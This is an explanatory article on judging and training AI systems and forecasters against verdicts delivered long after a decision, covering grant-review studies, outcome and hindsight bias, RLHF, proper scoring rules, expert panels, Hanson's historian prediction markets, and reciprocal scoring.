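# Training and evaluating AI on judgments delivered long after the decision

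## What does it mean to judge an AI's decision later?

A *deferred verdict* is a judgment that people or an AI evaluator make well after a decision, usually with more information than anyone had at the time. People who train and test AI systems usually judge an output within seconds or days, which is too early for many decisions. A research grant, a treatment plan or an investment can look sensible at first and turn out badly, or the reverse, and people who know what happened afterwards may be best placed to assess it. Researchers in forecasting, robotics and language model training have all used such later knowledge, some to score AI systems and some to train them.

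### One recommendation, three dates

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two research projects. Project A aims to develop a new vaccine, and project B aims to develop a cheaper diagnostic test. An AI adviser reads both proposals and recommends A, which the foundation funds. Experts could assess that recommendation the same day by checking whether the argument for A is sound. They could assess it two years later, when project A ends, by looking at the results. Or a panel could assess it after ten years by looking at whether other scientists built on the work and whether any patient benefited.

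Parts of this already happen. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) describes how the funder La Caixa uses language models to pick out the proposals that look weakest. Two human experts then read each of these quickly, and the funder rejects those that both experts also consider weak.

Same-day judgment is easy to get, but it is hard to say what it measures. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models' rankings of 2,267 British grant applications with those of the original reviewers. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, the best model's ranking correlated with an individual reviewer's at 0.19 on average. This is low, but the reviewers correlated with each other at only 0.24, and the models saw only two sections of each application.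 Figures like these measure agreement among judges who look at the same proposal with roughly the same information, but they don't show which judge was right about the research.

Predicting the research itself is even harder. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Leading models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human specialists about 20%. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested something closer to the choice between A and B. Groups of five experts saw two competing ideas in language processing and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

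*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the date of judgment matters. Reviewers first scored written research ideas, some from human experts and some from an AI agent. The ideas were then randomly assigned to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out. New reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects. The AI ideas outscored the human ideas on expected effectiveness by 6.00 to 4.83 out of 10 on paper, but trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 after execution. With so few projects, the final deficit could be chance, but the steeper fall in the AI ideas' scores was statistically significant. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to the ideas of current systems. The results are more informative about the reviewers, whose scores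 on paper mostly correlated only weakly with the scores after execution.

### Outcomes, verdicts and luck

Anyone can look up whether project A's vaccine entered a human trial within two years. A fact like this, which settles a question without anyone judging quality, is an *event outcome*. *ForecastBench* (2024), a running test of AI forecasting, uses questions of this type, and those it draws from public datasets come due between seven days and ten years after the forecast. To answer "Was A the better project to fund?", somebody has to decide what counts as better and weigh one kind of benefit against another, and their answer is a verdict.

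A panel that knows how a project turned out still has to decide how much each kind of result matters. *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research* (Wooding, Hanney and colleagues, 2014) reports on Retrosight, a project that studied 29 heart and stroke research grants at least 14 years after the work began. Nine panel members read summaries of each case, with citation data and outside reviews, and rated it from 0 to 9 on five measures, including new knowledge, influence on policy and benefit to health. They then met for two days to discuss the ratings on which they differed most, and rated everything again. The organisers wanted the meeting to clear up misunderstandings of the evidence but leave real differences of judgment alone. Across the 29 grants, knowledge production did not correlate with wider impact on policy, health and the economy. So two panels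 could read the same file on project A and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, if one cared about science and the other about patients.

Some evidence will also be missing however long the panel waits. The foundation never funded B, so the panel can see what A achieved but has to guess what B would have achieved, unless another funder paid for it.

The result of a decision depends partly on luck, so it can be a poor measure of how good the decision was given what the decision-maker knew, or could have found out, at the time. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a vaccine idea that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. If nobody could have foreseen the side effects, it would be unfair to judge a reasonable idea, or the adviser that recommended it, by that result.

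Human judges find it hard to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch doctors written cases describing a patient's care. The care was the same for every reader, but the ending varied at random. In a case of abdominal pain, 88% of the doctors who read a good ending rated the care adequate, compared with 84% of those who read no ending and 44% of those who read a bad one. This is *outcome bias*, the effect of knowing the result on a rating of the decision. The doctors also showed *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it. Those who had read a bad ending put the chance of one at 32%, while those who had read no ending put it at 15%. Neither effect appeared in a headache case where the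 care was excellent, so good enough care may offer some protection against these biases.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, repeated an older experiment by Baron and Hershey. Respondents rated a physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave it 1.66 on average when the patient lived and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the operation was safer in the second case, with a stated risk of 2% rather than 8%.

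A single grant can fail through bad luck, so one failure is weak evidence about the adviser. Over thousands of grants, good and bad luck roughly cancel, and an adviser whose choices keep producing better results is probably choosing better. Few foundations make thousands of comparable grants, though. Averaging also does not remove a bias that pushes every rating the same way, such as a habit of treating all failures as foreseeable.

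### How a judgment trains a system

A *policy* is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. It is usually a neural network that takes the current situation as input and assigns a probability to each possible action. A *reward* is a number that training is meant to increase. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that brought more reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It switches the heater at random at first, but after many rounds of trial and error it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm.

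A thermometer supplies the thermostat's reward within minutes, but no instrument can measure the quality of a funding recommendation, or much else that people want from a language model. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) was one way to supply a reward in such cases. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

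In the standard setup, as Lambert explains, each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the reward covers only that answer. If the foundation's adviser learned in this way, its training would favour recommendations that raters like on the day they read them. What project A went on to do would not affect the reward unless someone changed the setup to include it.

### Scoring a probability

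Besides naming a winner, the adviser can state a probability, say 0.7, that a panel in ten years will call A the better choice. The foundation then needs a rule for scoring that probability against the panel's eventual answer, and some obvious rules fail.

Take the plain distance between forecast and answer, with 1 for "A was better" and 0 for "it was not". A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects an average penalty of 0.42. Reporting 1 instead brings the expected penalty down to 0.30, so this score encourages exaggeration. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which forecasters can do no better, on average and by their own lights, than to report what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which squares the distance:

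(r − y)²

Here r is the reported probability, y is 1 or 0, and a lower penalty is better. A report of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.09 if the panel favours A and 0.49 if it does not. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Overstating confidence by reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25, as does hedging by reporting 0.5. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the rule to the meteorologist Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly.

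Luck affects this score too. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability gets an average score of 0.21 in this example. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score. A few lucky or unlucky cases can easily outweigh that difference, so it takes many settled questions to tell a good adviser from a slightly worse one.

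The rule also works the same way regardless of where y comes from. If y records whether a trial took place, the forecaster's best report is an honest estimate of whether it did. If y records a panel's verdict, the best report is an honest estimate of that verdict, which forecasts A's merit only to the extent that the verdict tracks merit.

### Three families of methods

Methods that use later knowledge differ in who supplies the signal, what the supplier knows that nobody knew at the time of the decision, and how the signal reaches the system.

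One group of methods scores forecasts against what later experts conclude. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a long-range version in *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. People would set money aside for historians a century or two from now to evaluate a random 1% of the works submitted to them, and betting markets would estimate those evaluations today. At a real return of 3% a year, each dollar saved would grow to $19 for the historians after a century. In the foundation's case, the adviser's forecast of 0.7 would be scored against the panel's later conclusion.

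*Hindsight relabeling* comes from robotics and doesn't require a judge. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) explains it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the shot as a failure, which provides little to learn from. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the method stores the attempt a second time, as a successful attempt to hit the spot where the puck went. If project A fails to produce a vaccine but yields a good diagnostic test, relabeling would turn its record into an example of how to get a diagnostic test, but wouldn't show whether funding A was wise.

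The third family, *delayed-outcome oversight*, uses results or verdicts as they arrive to reward, correct or audit the system that made the decision. For instance, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of the RLHF method but has raters assess an AI's advice after seeing simulated consequences.

| Family | Who supplies the later signal? | What do they know that nobody knew at the time? | How does it reach the system? |
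|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts scored by later experts | A panel, often years later | What A produced and what the field has since learned | As a score on the stated probability |
| Hindsight relabeling | A program that reads the record of the attempt | Where the attempt ended up | As a training example with a new goal |
| Delayed-outcome oversight | Users, experts, an AI evaluator or a measurement | Some or all of the consequences | As a reward, a correction or an audit finding |

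These categories can overlap. If the foundation trained its adviser on Brier scores computed from the panel's verdicts, it would be using both later experts and delayed-outcome oversight.

### The price of waiting

Each later date for judging a decision adds information but also has a drawback. The Retrosight team chose grants from 1989 to 1993 as a compromise, because older projects had had more time to produce results but reliable information about them was harder to get. Even with this compromise, six of the 28 researchers the team first drew at random declined to take part, and three more case studies were never finished.

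For an AI system, the delay is often the larger problem. An adviser that makes 100 recommendations a year will have made 200 before the first two-year project ends, and 1,000 before the first ten-year panel meets. By then the foundation will almost certainly be using a different model. Developers can partly avoid the delay by training on old decisions whose results are already known. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) does this with pairs of competing research ideas and their later scores, taken from public benchmark leaderboards. This approach works where past cases are plentiful and resemble the new ones, which is much more true of AI benchmarks than of vaccines.

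The panel's standards can also change during the wait, along with the evidence. Panel members retire and their successors may hold different standards, and an adviser used for a decade may have shaped what those successors read and believe. A panel that marks project A down in 2036 could be responding to news about the vaccine or to a new opinion about which research deserves money, and the adviser's Brier score would be the same in both cases.

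## How can forecasts be scored against what experts will later conclude?

For the foundation to score its adviser's forecast of 0.7, the organisers have to design the whole procedure before they collect the first forecast. Forecasters can only predict the verdict of a panel that meets in ten years if they know who will be on it, what evidence it will use, and how the organisers will turn its verdict into a number.

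### From question to payment

Scoring a forecast this way requires a precise question. "Was A the better project?" doesn't specify who will judge, when, on what evidence, or how many of them must agree. A usable version might be, "In June 2036, after reading a file on both projects, will at least five of the nine panel members say that A was the better one to fund?" The question also needs a rule for awkward cases, such as a panel with only six members left, or a majority who think nobody can say what B would have achieved.

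*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) about the future of AI. Respondents see the resolution criteria when they forecast, because people who interpret a vague question differently can each claim afterwards to have been right. The institute still had to drop one question, about AI use in school lessons, because of substantial misreadings.

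The forecasters then give their probabilities, often with written reasons. In LEAP's first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Once the forecasts are in, the organisers draw some of the questions at random for judgment. If forecasters knew the draw in advance, they would put their work into those questions and guess at the rest.

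Years later the panel meets and reads the file. Its members should probably not see the forecasts until they have reached their own judgments, since seeing a forecast can pull their estimates towards it. The organisers then combine the members' answers using the rule specified in the question, such as a majority vote or the median rating.

Finally, the organisers pay the forecasters using a proper scoring rule. Forecasters then maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe, but the rule does not guarantee that they will gain enough from research to justify the effort. Suppose the foundation pays $100 × (1 − Brier penalty) for each question. Somebody who knows nothing and reports 0.5 is sure to receive $75, while somebody who works out that the true chance is 0.7 and reports it can expect $79. The extra $4 is unlikely to motivate a week of reading, especially if it isn't paid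 until 2036.

### Judging only a sample

Expert time is usually the largest cost. A foundation with 100 grants might afford a thorough ten-year review of only ten. It can still collect useful forecasts on all 100 if it picks the ten at random and adjusts the scores.

Let S be the penalty that a forecast would receive if the panel judged the question, and let s be the probability that the draw picks that question. The organisers record S/s for a question that the panel judges and 0 for one that it does not. The expected score is then

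s × (S/s) + (1 − s) × 0 = S

The forecaster faces the same expected penalty as if the panel judged everything, so an honest report is still the best one. The drawback is extra noise:

variance with sampling = variance without sampling + (1/s − 1) × (average of S²)

If a forecaster correctly reports a probability of 0.7, the squared-error penalty is 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.034. Suppose the panel judges each question with a probability of one in ten, and the penalty on each judged question is multiplied by ten to make up for the unjudged ones, which score zero. The variance then rises to 0.733, about 22 times as much.

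Much of this increase occurs because the number of questions drawn is random. If an organiser always draws exactly ten of the 100 and averages their scores, the result is about as noisy as any other average over ten questions. So the foundation gets 100 forecasts and needs only ten verdicts, but it learns no more about its adviser's skill than it would by asking ten questions and scoring them all.

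The factor 1/s also applies to payments. If the panel judges one question in a hundred, each payment has to be a hundred times larger to give forecasters the same incentive. People who dislike risk may then decline to take part, or hedge their reports towards 0.5.

Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting tools, calls the general scheme *prediction-augmented evaluation*. It can use any careful but slow method of judging. For example, a trusted reviewer might score research papers from 1 to 10. Forecasters spend a month predicting her scores for 100 papers, and she then reviews ten of them, chosen at random. Reviewing so few lets her spend 40 hours on each paper instead of four. After several rounds, outsiders can see how well the forecasts match her scores and decide how far to trust the forecasts for papers she didn't review. Gooen suggests that AI systems could eventually do the forecasting.

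He also considers letting the reviewer pick the papers whose forecasts look most doubtful. That would make better use of her time, but forecasters would then have a reason to concentrate on the papers they expect her to pick.

### An experiment with one judge

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how, in 2019, a group of forecasting enthusiasts used Gooen's approach to try to predict the judgments of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher who writes blog posts checking the claims in books. Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and made a first estimate of how likely it was to be true. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude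 after about 45 minutes of research. Everyone answered with a spread of values between 0% and 100%, because even Van Nostrand might be unsure how confident she would be after more research.

The forecasters didn't know which claims she would study. Eight of the ten were drawn, and she spent six hours on them. To save her time, the organisers gave her the facts and sources from the forecasters' comments, with all probabilities and opinions removed. After settling on her answers, she saw the removed material too and could change them, but never did. She later spent three more hours on each of two claims and, a week after the experiment, answered the others again from her notes. The organisers found her highly consistent.

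Accuracy was scored using the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual answer. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts have lower scores. The pooled predictions of 19 forecasters, recruited through forecasting platforms and events connected to the effective altruism movement, averaged −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to a yes-or-no event that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving 5% to such an event.

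The organisers later ran a version with paid online crowdworkers, who also scored about −4. These workers did not know whose judgments they were predicting, had less time and were paid under a different scheme, so it is hard to say how much of the gap was due to skill.

The 19 forecasters' pooled answer to a question cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. The companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, puts the return on each unit of money and time at 72% to 73% of the return from her own work. Together these figures imply that the forecasters supplied a little under nine-tenths as much information as she did. The calculation treats her verdicts as the truth and leaves out the organisers' own time. But most of the benefit came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might have done nearly as well for much less money.

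With eight claims and one judge, this is mainly evidence that the method can work. Two earlier runs, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, predicted Van Nostrand's judgments poorly. The forecasters also chose some of the facts she read, which could have nudged her verdicts towards their predictions. Her advantage over them was 45 minutes of reading per claim, and no new events took place between their forecasts and her verdicts. The experiment therefore tested whether a crowd can stand in for a careful judge, which is probably easier than predicting what a panel will think in ten years.

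The payment rule also gave forecasters a reason to withhold useful facts, because they earned more the further they beat the group's pooled forecast, and sharing a fact would help the others. Several forecasters still wrote detailed comments.

One commenter questioned paying forecasters to predict a judge's verdicts, because nobody then earns anything by telling the judge that she is biased. A judge who wants 100 questions answered could instead hire researchers and pay them according to how good their work seems. The organisers had a partial remedy in mind, which was to also ask forecasters what they themselves believe. A forecaster who predicts the judge well but disagrees with her may know something she doesn't.

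### Historians as judges

In *How To Fund Prestige Science* (2018), Robin Hanson proposed a much longer wait, with prediction markets on how future historians will rank today's scientific work. Every paper would have a small chance of being selected for review in, say, 30 years. Several groups of historians, unaware of each other, would study each selected paper and rank it against others of its time. They would consider how important its topic was, whether its claims were true and new, how good its arguments were, and how much influence it had or could have had with more attention. The median of the groups' rankings would become the official ranking.

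Traders would buy and sell assets that pay out only if historians review the paper, and that pay more if the paper ranks higher. The price would immediately provide an estimate of the paper's rank if reviewed. Traders could sell an asset instead of holding it for 30 years, as people do with long-term bonds. This helps the forecaster who would otherwise have to wait until 2036 for four dollars.

Hanson also wants each historian to face perhaps a one-in-three chance of review by other historians 30 years later, with those reviewers facing review in turn. Traders would bet on how closely the later historians will agree with each current historian, and the organisers would use the market prices to choose whom to employ. This would give the historians a reason to be careful, but it would also reward them for agreeing with their successors, who could share their mistakes.

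Random selection and compound interest make the scheme affordable in theory. The hundred-year version on Overcoming Bias assumes a 3% return and a 1% chance of review, so a $10 fee for each submitted work would give historians nearly $20,000 for each one they review. *Intellectual Prestige Futures* uses the American stock market's average real return of 7% since 1871, at which one dollar grows to a million in 204 years, before taxes. In *Reforming Academic Incentives*, Hanson pitches a trial of the idea, which he calls "more worth trying than known to work". He suggests a nearer-term budget of about $5 million for six professors to spend six years on the expert analysis, followed by $100 million to pick ten people using the market prices.

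Historians who receive money from grateful authors might be tempted to give everyone top marks. Ranking the works prevents this, as does having historians divide a fixed total of attention among the works, so they can give one work more only by giving another less. Hanson would have the historians ask how attention should have been divided for the world to reach valuable truths sooner.

One drawback of waiting this long is that a historian in 2126 will know less about the circumstances of a 2026 paper than its readers do now. Hanson answers that later historians will know which lines of research proved productive and will have better tools for tracing influence. This is plausible for a result that other scientists built on, but less convincing for a good idea that everybody ignored, since the historians would have to imagine what might have followed from it. The foundation's panel has the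 same problem with project B.

One commenter on Hanson's posts doubted that future historians would be fairer to people who lost an argument, since the winners' admirers tend to write the history. He asked whether an eighteenth-century American who opposed independence would get a fairer hearing today than at the time. The reply was that some biases last but others fade, so neglected authors still have a better chance with posterity than with their contemporaries.

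Another commenter, under *More Academic Prestige Futures*, expected scientists to learn which features of a study raise its price and to massage their data to produce them. Academics already massage data to get published, so the markets might not make things worse. Hanson expects authors to buy assets in their own work to push up the price. He thinks other traders will anticipate this and bet against them, which would bring money into the market.

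Prices could also change the history they are supposed to predict. If journals accept the papers with the highest prices, those papers will gain readers and influence partly because of the price. Asking historians how much influence a paper *should* have had reduces this problem, but the historians would still have to work out how much of the paper's success was due to the market.

Hanson has suggested a test that does not require waiting a century. Several teams of historians would independently rank a random selection of scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago. The organisers would then check how much the teams agree, and how that agreement varies with the field, the time elapsed and the effort spent. Repeating the exercise a decade or two later would show how much the rankings change. Retrosight, which rated 29 heart and stroke grants, came fairly close to a single round of this. However,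 it used one panel, so nobody knows whether a second panel would have given similar ratings.

### Questions that no event will settle

A *resolution council* is a standing group of experts who answer forecasting questions that have no clear factual answer. Some organisers of the Van Nostrand experiment had earlier set one up for AI, with researchers who volunteered their judgment.

Such a council can help when the literal outcome doesn't answer the intended question. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 an AI system would be able to reach superhuman skill at Othello purely by playing against itself. This was very likely possible by 2020, but if nobody had built the system, the forecast would be wrong on a strict reading. A council could decide whether researchers *could* have built it with the technology of the time. It could also compare results across different benchmarks, decide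 what counts as "learning from scratch", or judge how promising a research programme looks after three years.

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, relies heavily on such a council. One question is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. Since the government probably won't publish the figure, the council would give its best estimate in good faith.

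The list also includes a question on which a council would add little, because a later verdict is better only if relevant evidence arrives in the meantime. The question is how much risk of human extinction comes from the first training run of a given size, and on this the council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". If the AI systems turn out to be harmless, the experts will know that, but they may still disagree about how dangerous the training run was beforehand.

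### Panels in current surveys

LEAP included questions of this kind in 2025 and 2026. In its first wave, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description, at that point, as the best match for actual progress. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose the rapid one.

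The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025 a critic objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a respondent thinks that rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Under squared-error scoring, her best answer is

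0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Her answer is higher than her actual belief because she allows for panelists who will get it wrong. A subtler problem is that some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of predicting the panel's view, and at least one later said he had. The institute corrected its wording in December. One of the report's authors defended the question itself, arguing that asking about the panel's later view makes it possible to reward accuracy where no fact would settle the matter. Reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict one another's answers, is based on the same reasoning.

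A question from spring 2026 avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median date, if the panelists do agree, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

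A panel can also have a much smaller role. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market based on a LEAP question, will be settled by a future edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey or by a similar study that an expert panel selects. The panel only chooses a suitable measurement, so its members' opinions about AI have less influence on the answer.

The institute has promised to run LEAP surveys for at least three years from 2025. The scenario question resolves at the end of 2030, and the AGI question could stay open until 2100, so these forecasts can be scored only if someone keeps the panel going and replaces members who leave.

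### Less noise, but the same bias

Panels could be useful even where an event settles the question. Gooen has suggested that, after the event, experts could estimate the probability that a well-informed forecaster should have given beforehand. The organisers would then score forecasts against this estimate. An event only provides a 1 or a 0, so a good panel's probability gives much more information about how close each forecast was.

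The benefit can be large. Suppose that each of many events has a true chance of 0.6. Forecaster A always says 0.6 and forecaster B always says 0.7. If the answer to a question is q, B's Brier penalty exceeds A's by

(0.7 − q)² − (0.6 − q)² = 0.13 − 0.2q

If the organisers score against events, q is 1 or 0. A does better by 0.13 when the event fails to happen, and B by 0.07 when it happens. On average A is ahead by 0.01 per question, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.098. For A's lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, the number of questions has to be

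(2 × 0.098 / 0.01)² ≈ 384

Now suppose the organisers score forecasts against a panel's estimates instead. These are right on average but vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently from one question to the next. A's average lead is still 0.01, but the lead's standard deviation is only 0.02 per question. The lead therefore reaches two standard errors after (2 × 0.02 / 0.01)² = 16 questions, compared with 384 when forecasts are scored against events.

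If the panel's estimates are too high by 0.1, so that they average 0.7, B moves ahead by 0.01 per question.

| What the organisers score against | A's average lead | Standard deviation | Questions needed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 0.01 | 0.098 | 384 | A |
| Unbiased panel | 0.01 | 0.02 | 16 | A |
| Panel that leans 0.1 too high | −0.01 | 0.02 | 16 | B |

After 16 questions, the organisers would be as confident in the wrong forecaster as they were in the right one before, and more questions would make them more confident still. A lean of 0.05 produces a tie, and a larger one favours B. If A notices the lean, A's best option is to report 0.7 as well and tie with B, so the panel's bias ends up in the forecasts.

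Hindsight bias is a worry because the panel knows what happened. The Dutch doctors who had read a bad ending put its chance at 32% instead of 15%, a shift of a fifth of the way from 15% to certainty. If a panel moves a fifth of the way towards whatever happened, an estimate of 0.6 becomes 0.68 when the event happens and 0.48 when it doesn't. These estimates average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.098, so this panel would be about as useful as the unbiased one in the example. But if only events that happen sway the panel, its estimates average 0.648 and A's lead almost disappears. Hindsight bias does the most damage when it is stronger in one direction, as it might be if failures are more memorable than successes.

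The organisers can check for a lean by comparing the panel's estimates with events. In this example, detecting a lean of 0.1 at two standard errors would take about 100 events. The organisers could then correct the panel's estimates and use the panel for other questions of the same type. The foundation can't do this for its question about A and B, because no event will reveal which project was better. Panels are most needed for questions like that one, where a lean is also hardest to detect.

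### A later AI as the judge

Gooen has also proposed leaving some hard questions until advanced AI exists and can help answer them. Forecasters today would predict the probabilities that such a system, or people using it, will eventually assign. The questions would resolve when the AI arrives rather than on a fixed date. A better judge should make fewer errors and might be able to answer questions that no current panel can.

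Suppose forecasters trust the judge to be unbiased and better informed than they are. A forecaster who thinks a claim is 70% likely should then expect the judge to give it 70% on average, even if she has no idea how the judge will reason. If she expected a higher figure, she would already have reason to raise her own. This weakens a commenter's objection that people cannot easily predict what someone smarter than themselves will conclude. The argument fails for questions about what is valuable, where a future AI could be well informed and still care about different things.

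The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if no question gets a verdict until the AI arrives, nobody can tell in the meantime which forecasters are accurate and deserve more weight. Organisers could mix in questions that come due sooner, as LEAP does, but that only helps if people who are good at the short-term questions are also good at the long-term ones. LEAP's organisers plan to study whether they are.

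Present systems can already do the more routine part of the work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses language models to write varied forecasting questions and work out the answers. Earlier automated efforts had mostly drawn on regular data such as weather records and stock prices. But judging which of two research projects was worth more is much harder than looking up what happened, and a foundation that wanted to leave that judgment to AGI might wait a long time. The median LEAP expert estimates that the panel will not agree that AGI exists until 2050, 14 years after the foundation's own experts are due to meet.

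## Can forecasters be scored against each other instead of waiting?

Instead of waiting for the 2036 verdict, the foundation could score its adviser this month against what other forecasters believe now. *Peer prediction* methods reward people for how well their answers match, or help to predict, other people's answers. Several are meant for questions that will stay open for decades or that no event will ever settle. A basic difficulty with these methods is that people can agree on an answer without doing any work on it.

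### Three forecasters and three ways to agree

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't see each other's answers. Each wins a large prize if all three answers match, and otherwise nobody wins anything.

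If all three answer 0, they all win, and anyone who switches to 500 million loses the prize. This is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. But three answers of 100 million are also an equilibrium, and so are three of 500 million. The organisers can't refuse to pay for the lazy answer, because they don't know which one it is.

Karger and colleagues remove the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always works hard and that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does. They also assume that everyone expects hard workers to reach the same answer and that the prize is worth the effort. They conclude that careful work is then the only equilibrium, since Bob and Charlie can win only by matching Anna.

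This is slightly too strong, because if Bob answers 0 anyway, the three can't match and Charlie has no reason to work either. The problem matters more in *reciprocal scoring*, the version the researchers recommend for real use. Organisers split the forecasters into two teams and pay each person according to how close she comes to the other team's median forecast. A single Anna in a team of twelve barely moves the median, so if her eleven teammates answer 0, the other team does best by answering 0 too. The method therefore works only if forecasters expect most of the other team to work hard, which is why the researchers want people with strong track records who know that the others have them too.

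A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten thought the best strategy was to shout "Let's all vote for X" and then vote for X. Forecasters who can't communicate could answer 50% to everything. The researchers' remedies include using more than two teams, keeping them anonymous, and requiring forecasters to contribute visibly to team discussions.

### Hiding what only you know

A forecaster who has worked hard may still not report what she believes. In the paper's model, she cares about the truth to some degree, α, and the prize adds a reward of strength π for being close to the other forecasters' average. With squared penalties for both distances, her best report is

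(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

Suppose a forecaster believes the answer is 500 million but expects the others to average 300 million. She reports 400 million if she cares equally about the truth and the prize, and 320 million if the prize matters nine times as much to her. The model avoids this by assuming that everyone has unbiased information and no prior opinion, so her best guess about the others is also her best guess about the truth.

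People usually do have prior opinions. Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that project A is better, and each forecaster reads one document, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. A forecaster whose document favours A should believe 0.7. Somebody on the other team, reading a different document, has a 58% chance of also seeing one that favours A (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). That person will say 0.7 in this case and 0.3 otherwise, for an average of

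0.58 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.53

If squared distance from that person's forecast determines her pay, she should report 0.53, and most of what she learned is lost.

Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it still has to persuade teammates, because one forecast won't move the median.

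### Does it work with real forecasters?

In June 2021, the researchers asked people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and analyzed data from 1,284 of them after exclusions. One group competed for $100 prizes by being closest to the actual outcomes (Brier scoring), and another by being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). The third group knew that nobody would score its forecasts and that a draw would decide the prizes. Another 17 superforecasters took the survey under Brier scoring.

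The table gives the median squared error in each group, rescaled so that the unscored group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower values are better.

| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error of the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring on the middle estimates and slightly worse (p = 0.03) on the full distributions, which also cover how uncertain people were. Both scored groups did better than the unscored group on both measures.

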